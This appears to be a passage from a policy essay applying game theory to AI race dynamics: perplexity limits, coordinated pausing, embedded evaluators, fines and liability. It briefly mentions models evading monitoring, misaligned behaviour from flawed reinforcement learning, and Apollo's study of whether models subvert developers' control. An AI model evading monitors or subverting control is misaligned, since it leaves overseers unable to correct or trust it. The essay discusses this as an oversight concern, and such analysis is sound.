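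Some developers worry most about automated AI research. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wants AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors, but it is hard to tell when that has begun. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on a closely related question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If an agreement required a pause once progress had doubled in speed, a developer could use the width of these estimates to deny in good faith that the condition had been met.

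### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a yardstick that is harder to argue about (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit is a level that no developer may go below. Pachocki reasons that most of what modern AI can do comes from training models to predict text, so progress in prediction shows how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

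Under his proposal, developers would commit to common limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own capabilities grow. Perplexity alone cannot measure how far a model exceeds people, so somebody would still have to define those limits numerically.

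Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese news report. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

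Kaplan's second objection, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

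Two analyses suggest that much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If so, a limit at GPT-4's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but little else until pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that the capability of downloadable models at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) as that of the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

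Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, support the idea with reservations in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that a company could easily game it. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, some cases would be unclear, such as when a company changes how it splits text into pieces or trains its models to predict several pieces at once.

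Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, the stock of better methods that researchers discover but cannot use under the limit. A company that then breaks the limit can jump most of the way back to the old trend. In the running example, overhang raises *c* and leaves rivals less time to respond. They would therefore like to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still favour a perplexity limit because it gains time and could serve as a first standard to amend later, but only if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and Pachocki does not specify one.

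### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a full procedure for pausing AI development. Under it, no developer has to stop until a test finds something dangerous.

1. Developers or outside bodies test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
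3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Step 3 changes developers' incentives. In the running example, a developer that finds a danger and pauses gets 10 if it pauses alone and 60 if its rival pauses too. If developers trust that their rivals will pause when they report a danger, they have much less reason to hide a bad result. But they can still avoid bad results by not testing. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests because testing takes time, and suggest whistleblower programmes or an outside body with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

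The scheme comes in four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and public pressure is the only penalty for carrying on, so that penalty would have to exceed 15 for a developer whose rival has paused. In the second, developers agree to pause, and a binding agreement would make a developer that breaks it liable. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models. The auditor learns of a failure directly and can tell everyone at once, which might also ease the antitrust problems of agreements between rivals. In the strongest, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator can fine developers that refuse.

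Alaga and Schuett leave open which models count as "similar" and how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure. A narrow definition of "similar" would let rivals continue with slightly different designs, while a broad one could halt the whole industry because of one company's failed test. On the threshold for failure, they cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the experts could agree to this without agreeing on what "sufficiently" means.

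A disagreement over Anthropic's models shows how hard this is in practice. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a pause had depended on that threshold, METR and Anthropic might have disagreed about whether to stop.

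### Why checking changes the game

In a single round, seeing a rival's breach is no use unless somebody can stop or punish it. In a repeated race, as the first section showed, the threat to race in every later round can sustain restraint. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Keeping to the agreement pays if:

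*a* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *c* + *δ*·*d* / (1 − *δ*)

The left side is the value of getting 60 in every round. The right side is the value of getting 75 once and 35 ever after. Rearranging gives:

*δ* ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

In the example this threshold is 0.375, as before, which is not demanding. But the formula holds only if the rival notices the breach and responds in the next round. If the rival needs *k* rounds, the defector collects 75 in each of them, and the condition becomes *δᵏ* ≥ 0.375.

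| Rounds before the rival responds | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.92 |

If a round lasts a month, restraint survives a delay of up to nine months when developers have a discount factor of 0.9, and up to four months when the factor is 0.8.

All of this depends on there being a later round in which to respond. A developer that gains a decisive lead may no longer care what its rivals do. Suppose each month of racing against a restrained rival brings a probability *w* of winning for good, and the winner then gets 75 in every later month. The condition becomes:

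(*δ*(1 − *w*))ᵏ ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent monthly chance of winning, restraint holds only if the response to a breach comes within four months. If the monthly chance is above about 58 per cent, even an immediate response comes too late to deter a breach. A larger prize would make restraint even harder to maintain. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. A developer that expects this to make an early lead permanent has little reason to fear retaliation, so an agreement with it needs an enforcer that can stop a breach while it is happening.

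Current checks are slow by this standard. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. Evaluators on site may know much sooner, but a rival that relies on published reports has to wait.

### False alarms and missed breaches

Inspectors make mistakes in both directions. Let *q* be the probability of an alarm when a developer has broken the agreement, *f* the probability of one when it has not, and *L* what an alarm costs the accused developer through retaliation. A breach gains 15 and raises the chance of an alarm from *f* to *q*, so the threat deters it only if:

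(*q* − *f*)·*L* > 15

If honest developers set off the alarm as often as cheats, no amount of retaliation will deter cheating.

A stricter standard of proof can be better even if it misses more breaches. Suppose one test catches 90 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 30 per cent of honest developers in each round. The loss from retaliation must then exceed 25, and an honest developer loses at least 7.5 a round on average to false alarms. Another test catches only half of all breaches but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest developers. The loss from retaliation must then be at least 31.25, but an honest developer's average loss to false alarms falls to about 0.6 a round.

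False alarms are also a reason not to retaliate forever. If each month brings a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and any alarm ends the agreement, it has a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years. Shorter retaliation can be enough to deter a breach. With a discount factor of 0.9 and reliable detection, one month of joint racing lowers the defector's payoff by 22.5, which is more than it gained from the breach. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, two months are enough.

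Tests for dangerous capabilities involve a different balance, because a missed danger can be far worse than a missed breach. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but they also want to avoid passing dangerous models, and they don't say how to balance the two. The balance depends on how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than a pause. If a developer would lose 6 units by pausing and 150 in a disaster that the pause would prevent, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 4 per cent. At a chance of 5 per cent, 19 pauses in 20 would turn out to have been unnecessary, and developers would have to keep accepting them.

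### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei says the key step in making any commitment on pacing verifiable is to have embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. He leaves checks between states to a later step.

METR's pilot of early 2026 shows that voluntary checks were far from that. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and no company had a right to approve the final report. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its own non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were not central and that it could not solidly defend, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. Allowing silent withdrawal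 would be a serious flaw in an agreement between rivals, because a developer could leave just before a breach without alerting anyone.

Anthropic went further in the autumn, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

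In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot judge the evidence for themselves. Even with full access, METR could not settle some questions, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks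 than others.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised employee-level access in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Safety researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

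The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This limit on publication is the most serious restriction for an agreement on development, because a developer that secretly exceeded a limit would do so with an internal model.

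Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people would spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

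By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outside researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Whichever side is right, the dispute became public within weeks because Apollo was free to describe its working conditions.

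These evaluators mostly study whether models are safe and whether safeguards work. Checking an agreement is a narrower job, because a rival only needs to know whether a developer has stayed within the limit. An evaluator could report that without revealing how the developer trains its models, so the report would need few redactions and could come out every month. To be trustworthy, it would have to cover every large training run, including those for internal models, and the developer could not have any say in which runs the evaluator saw.

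## Setting penalties through regulation

A monthly report that a developer has exceeded the limit achieves little unless the developer is penalized. Karpf (2026) raises this objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

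A law also applies to developers that would never sign an agreement, and each developer knows that its rivals face the same rule. Amodei chose to delay one model and is now asking Congress to slow the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

### How large a penalty must be

Let *P* be the expected penalty for racing, the fine multiplied by the chance that a racing developer has to pay it. The law applies to every developer, so the penalty lowers both *c* and *d* by *P*. In the running example, racing alone is worth 75 − *P* and joint racing is worth 35 − *P*.

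| Expected penalty | Racing alone | Joint racing | Game | Restraint is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never |
| 16 | 59 | 19 | Stag hunt | *p* is above 90% |
| 20 | 55 | 15 | Stag hunt | *p* is above 50% |
| 24 | 51 | 11 | Stag hunt | *p* is above 10% |
| 30 | 45 | 5 | Restraint is dominant | Always |

When the penalty *P* is between 15 and 25, the two limits given in the first section, the trust threshold is (25 − *P*)/10, so each extra unit of penalty lowers it by ten percentage points. A regulator that sets the penalty slightly too low therefore achieves nothing, but raising it by a few units can make a large difference.

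The fine itself usually has to be much larger than these figures. If the regulator catches only half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 30 to produce a stag hunt and 50 to make restraint dominant. Delay raises the required fine further. Suppose a case takes three years, and the developer values money a year from now at 80 per cent of money today. The fine then counts for about half as much, so the two thresholds rise to 59 and 98. A fine of 98 is more than the 75 the developer gets by racing alone, and may be more than it can pay.

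Regulators may also hesitate to punish a whole industry. If they fine a developer that races alone but not two that race together, *c* falls and *d* stays at 35. An expected penalty of 30 then produces only a stag hunt, with a trust threshold of 62.5 per cent. No fine of this kind can make restraint dominant, because a developer that expects its rival to race also expects no fine if it races too.

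A penalty can produce chicken instead of a stag hunt if the gain from defecting exceeds the loss from restraining alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 95, because the leader can expect to take most of the market. The gain from defecting is now 35, while the loss from restraining alone is still 25. With a penalty of 30, racing alone yields 65 and joint racing yields 5. Racing remains the best reply to restraint (65 against 60), but restraint is now the best reply to racing (10 against 5). One developer therefore races and pays the fine, and the other holds back. The regulator might take the second developer's compliance as a sign that the law is working, even though the first is paying the fine to race alone. Restraint becomes dominant only when the penalty exceeds 35.

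### What current fines amount to

Three laws that apply to the most advanced models set maximum fines.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

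Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour.

The European maximum is 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover, which can make it far less serious than it looks for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. At its pace in the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $5.6 billion a year. Three per cent of that is $168 million, which is less than a day's revenue at its pace a year later. Three per cent of a year's revenue at the later pace would be about $2 billion.

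Nobody has measured the gain from defecting in dollars, but it does not have to be large to exceed the American fines. If breaking a rule raised a company's revenue by 1 per cent for one quarter of this size, and a tenth of the increase were profit, the company would gain $17 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the company were sure to be fined. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but regulators would have to prove each violation.

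The American laws also do not penalize racing itself. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish required documents, making false statements about its risks, not reporting serious incidents or breaking its own published safety framework, but the law does not limit how fast it may develop AI. The European Commission can, in addition to fining a company, order it to restrict a model's availability in the EU market or withdraw it. That could cost the company far more than the fine, but the company could still use the model internally elsewhere.

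Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework for federal law, would go further than the state laws by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that it includes civil penalties for false statements and the power to block risky models. According to BestHub, a technology site, penalties would rise for repeat violations and depend on a company's global annual revenue, which would at least make the fines grow with the company.

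### When penalties do harm

Penalties large enough to change developers' behaviour can also stop work whose benefits outweighed its risks. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have studied this problem using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model pairs of developers that race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses its winnings. A third type starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. Developers earn some income each round, and the first to finish also wins a large prize, or shares it in a tie. If an unsafe developer is found out in any round, it earns nothing for that round.

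In a short race, the prize matters so much more than the other payments that they can be ignored. If two safe developers get 1 each, a safe developer gets 0 against an unsafe rival, which gets 2*s*(1 − *r*). Two unsafe developers get *s*(1 − *r*) each. Joint safety is therefore better for them than joint racing if:

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safety tends to spread by imitation if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 1 to be greater than 3*s*(1 − *r*), or:

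*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe development is 50 per cent faster, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent.

| Risk of disaster | Better for the developers | What spreads | Effect of penalties on their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Can lower it |
| 33–78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | Can raise it |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | None |

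In the middle range, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67 per cent. Above that, they face a stag hunt, but its trust threshold is more than half, so unsafe development still tends to prevail.

The chance of being found out does not appear in either limit. Losing a round's income hardly matters to a developer that still expects to win the prize. Fines based on current revenue could fail for the same reason if companies are racing for a much larger future market. But in a long race, where each round's income matters more, a high chance of being found out makes unsafe development rare.

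The model's case against over-regulation depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure the developers' average payoff, and they get similar results in a variant where a disaster also hurts the other racers. Neither calculation includes harm to the public. If each disaster harmed outsiders nine times as much as it harmed the developer, the first limit would fall from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent, and far fewer risks would count as harmless innovation.

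*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the safe developers somewhat. If the punishment stops both developers completely and the prize is large, safe development prevails throughout the middle range of risk. The punishment works because it keeps the unsafe developer from reaching the prize, which a fine on its income would not do. But it can also suppress risk-taking at low levels of risk, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Rewards that help safe developers move faster avoid this problem in several scenarios, although they are of little use to a regulator that wants to slow the race.

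### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator would have to know *s* and *r* to penalise unsafe development only where it does harm, and both are hard to estimate while a technology is new. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) suggest letting developers choose whether to be subject to punishment.

Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that breaks it faces a penalty, which its rival or an outside institution can impose. A developer that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment. At low risk, developers mostly refuse to commit and take risks. At intermediate risk, they mostly commit, keep their word and punish those that break theirs. At high risk, most develop safely without any commitment.

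This works because a developer that is willing to commit will race if its rival refuses. In the running example, a developer that refuses can therefore expect 35, with no chance of 75, while a commitment that both sides keep is worth 60 to each. The penalty for breaking the commitment must still exceed 15, or 25 if a signatory is to hold back even when it expects the other to cheat. In the model, some developers commit and then cheat when punishment is ineffective.

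SB 53 partly resembles this arrangement because a developer writes its own safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. But the developer's rivals do not have to make comparable promises, and the developer can revise its framework. A more basic weakness of a purely voluntary system is that developers can refuse to commit, which may be what the law needs to prevent when their risks fall on the public.

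All of these results come from models, and real companies may not respond to expected losses as smoothly as the companies in the models do. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, for example, players did not clearly respond to a higher risk of losing everything.

### Paying regulators to find breaches

A higher chance of detection allows a regulator to set lower fines, but somebody has to pay for the inspections. In a proposed regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets. Competition between these regulators might produce better tests.

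Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, examine what would make private regulators do this work well. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and the companies see that decision before they choose how safe to be. In the model, a high-quality regulator loses 1 per company before any government payment, while a low-quality regulator breaks even and detects nothing.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can defeat its own purpose. Suppose good tests are enough to make every company behave safely. A high-quality regulator then has nobody to catch, so it collects no bounty and loses 1 on each company. It does better by abandoning the tests, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty does not help, because the regulator still collects nothing when every company is safe.

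Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. If the payment is 2, a high-quality regulator whose companies behave safely makes a profit of 1. A low-quality regulator whose companies behave unsafely loses the payment and makes nothing, but only if the government finds out what it missed. The government therefore still needs good monitoring of its own and cannot rely on a disaster to reveal what the regulator missed.

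Deterrence also depends on what a regulator does after it detects an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues assume that the regulator slows the company to a fraction of the safe speed. According to their payoff table, an unsafe company slowed to half the safe speed still has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. Forcing a company to stop is a stronger deterrent than slowing it for a while.

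In the model, regulatory markets appear to balance safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. This result is weaker support for using a regulatory market in today's industry, which has only about five leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with so few developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

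### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Each would change a different part of the race.

| Principle | What the law would require | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Makes work on unreleased models harder to hide |
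| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and the government can block their release, training or internal use | Can stop a developer from collecting the gain from racing |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have | Raises the chance of detection |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | Makes a lead grow more slowly |
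| Pacing | An agency blocks models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security | Sets the limit that developers must keep to |

The power to block training is the most far-reaching part of the proposal. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares it to a licence to train. A company could not just pay a fine and keep racing. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh points out that OpenAI's call for limits, made the same day, specifies no government role or means of enforcement.

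Anthropic has begun following the fourth principle on its own, but for only 14 days instead of 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competition. The difference also fits the running example, in which a company loses 25 by restraining alone and so has good reason to support a stricter rule for everyone than it will adopt by itself.

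Forecasts suggest that even the longer wait would gain only limited time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. If the 14-day wait applied throughout this period instead, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

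Lifland supports the first three principles and the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about how to set the pace. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on the compute that companies may use for AI research. According to Parekh, this is because thresholds slow companies down and also reward them for making models safer. Lifland prefers compute limits, partly because the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over whether a model is safe enough. METR and Anthropic's disagreement about whether a threshold had been crossed supports Lifland's argument, although compute limits also become less effective as AI methods improve.

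These principles would be hard to enact in federal law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules. But the president, whose administration prefers light regulation, could veto a bill. Amodei wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may change completely in that time. States can move sooner, and he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that they can exceed.

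### If regulators know too little

A regulator can be wrong about how much developers gain by racing, how dangerous their work is, and whether they have broken the rules. These errors require different responses.

If the regulator is sure that a limit is worthwhile but unsure how much developers gain from defecting, it should set the penalty high. In the example, both developers restrain and get 60 whether the expected penalty is 30 or 60, so the higher penalty does not hurt them as long as honest developers are not fined. An expected penalty of 14 is too low to change what they do. A higher penalty does hurt honest developers if inspectors make mistakes, because they will sometimes have to pay it too. And if the limit itself is a mistake, a high penalty makes the mistake harder to escape.

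A regulator may also be too slow to use the powers it has. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed framework in which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to test models before release. The body could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. Such a rule would restrain developers only as far as the testers could keep up with them. Making developers wait for the results would solve this problem, but a staff shortage could then delay safe models too.

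Lifland accepts that officials will have to make disputed decisions about blocking models. He still thinks the government should have this power, because companies are worse placed to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

### If leading companies write the rules

Rules with high fixed costs can protect established companies, since start-ups find it harder to pay for audits and lawyers. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues mention this danger in their case against over-regulation. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed industry rules when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

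Good design can reduce the danger. Anthropic's June framework, as BestHub describes it, would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations in training and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. It would also rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one. A waiting period is unlikely to protect the leader, because it puts the heaviest burden on whichever company has the best model.

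However, a recent episode shows why critics want to read the exact wording of such laws. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026), a draft federal text from Anthropic leaked, and Amodei admitted on 7 December that its provisions for overriding state law were too broad. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation. He also argued in his November essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that following the rules should not protect companies from liability for harm.

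### If developers move elsewhere

A developer can also respond to a penalty by moving to a country without one. If it would lose 12 in customers, staff and access to chips by moving, then even a very large fine can reduce its payoff from racing by at most 12. In the running example, this is less than the gain from defecting, so the developers remain in a prisoner's dilemma. To make restraint dominant, both the expected penalty and the loss from moving must exceed 25.

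If governments regulate sales as well as development, developers have less reason to move abroad to avoid the rules. The EU AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU, so a developer gains little by moving its offices if it still wants European customers. This works less well for limits on training, because a developer can train a model abroad and use it to build the next one without selling it to anyone.

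Foreign rivals that never depended on the regulated market are harder to penalize. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the US has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that.

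## Making racing costly through liability and insurance

A regulator can fine a developer only for breaking an existing rule. Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, so nobody has to decide in advance how fast is too fast. If racing makes harm more likely, a developer that races expects to pay more in damages, and its expected payoff from racing falls by that extra amount.

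Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product, but Askell and colleagues point out that safety failures also hurt people who never bought it, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Without liability, much of this harm costs the developer nothing, so companies tend to spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a developer's system causes a harm of 1,000, in the same illustrative units as the payoffs. If the developer has to pay for the full harm, racing costs it 50 on average. Racing alone is then worth 25 and joint racing −15, so restraint is the better choice whatever its rivals do.

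### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. US law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, but victims of most other harms have to prove negligence. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples of these dangerous activities, and argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

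Courts often judge whether a company was careful by looking at what other companies do. If every developer races, racing may look normal, and then only a developer that races alone will have to pay damages. Like fines with the same limit, these damages can produce a stag hunt but cannot make restraint dominant.

Negligence liability also does little to discourage dangerous projects that a company carries out carefully. A developer that runs every test a court could expect can go on to build a riskier model, and the public bears the remaining risk. Strict liability would make the developer take that risk into account too.

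### When the harm is larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that liability beyond what a company can pay doesn't affect its incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000. A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for may therefore take too little care, or start a project it would have rejected if it had to pay for all the possible harm.

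The next table applies this to the running example. Racing still adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a harm of 1,000.

| Most the developer can pay | Expected cost of racing | Racing alone | Joint racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 65 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | 20 | 55 | 15 | Stag hunt, with a threshold of 50% |
| 600 | 30 | 45 | 5 | Restraint is dominant |
| 1,000 | 50 | 25 | −15 | Restraint is dominant |

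Liability starts to change the game when the developer can pay more than 300, and makes restraint the dominant strategy above 500. Harm beyond what the developer can pay makes no difference, so a developer with 200 would still race if the possible harm were 100,000. Weil makes the same point in an essay in Noema, where he writes that a company already bankrupted by an accident has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

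Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful company pays nothing. Suppose a restrained developer has a 3 per cent chance of causing the harm, a racing one has an 8 per cent chance, and neither can pay more than 200. Under strict liability, a restrained developer expects to pay 6 and a racing one 16. The difference is only 10, so both still race. Under negligence, a restrained developer pays nothing and a racing one still expects to pay 16, a difference just large enough to produce a stag hunt.

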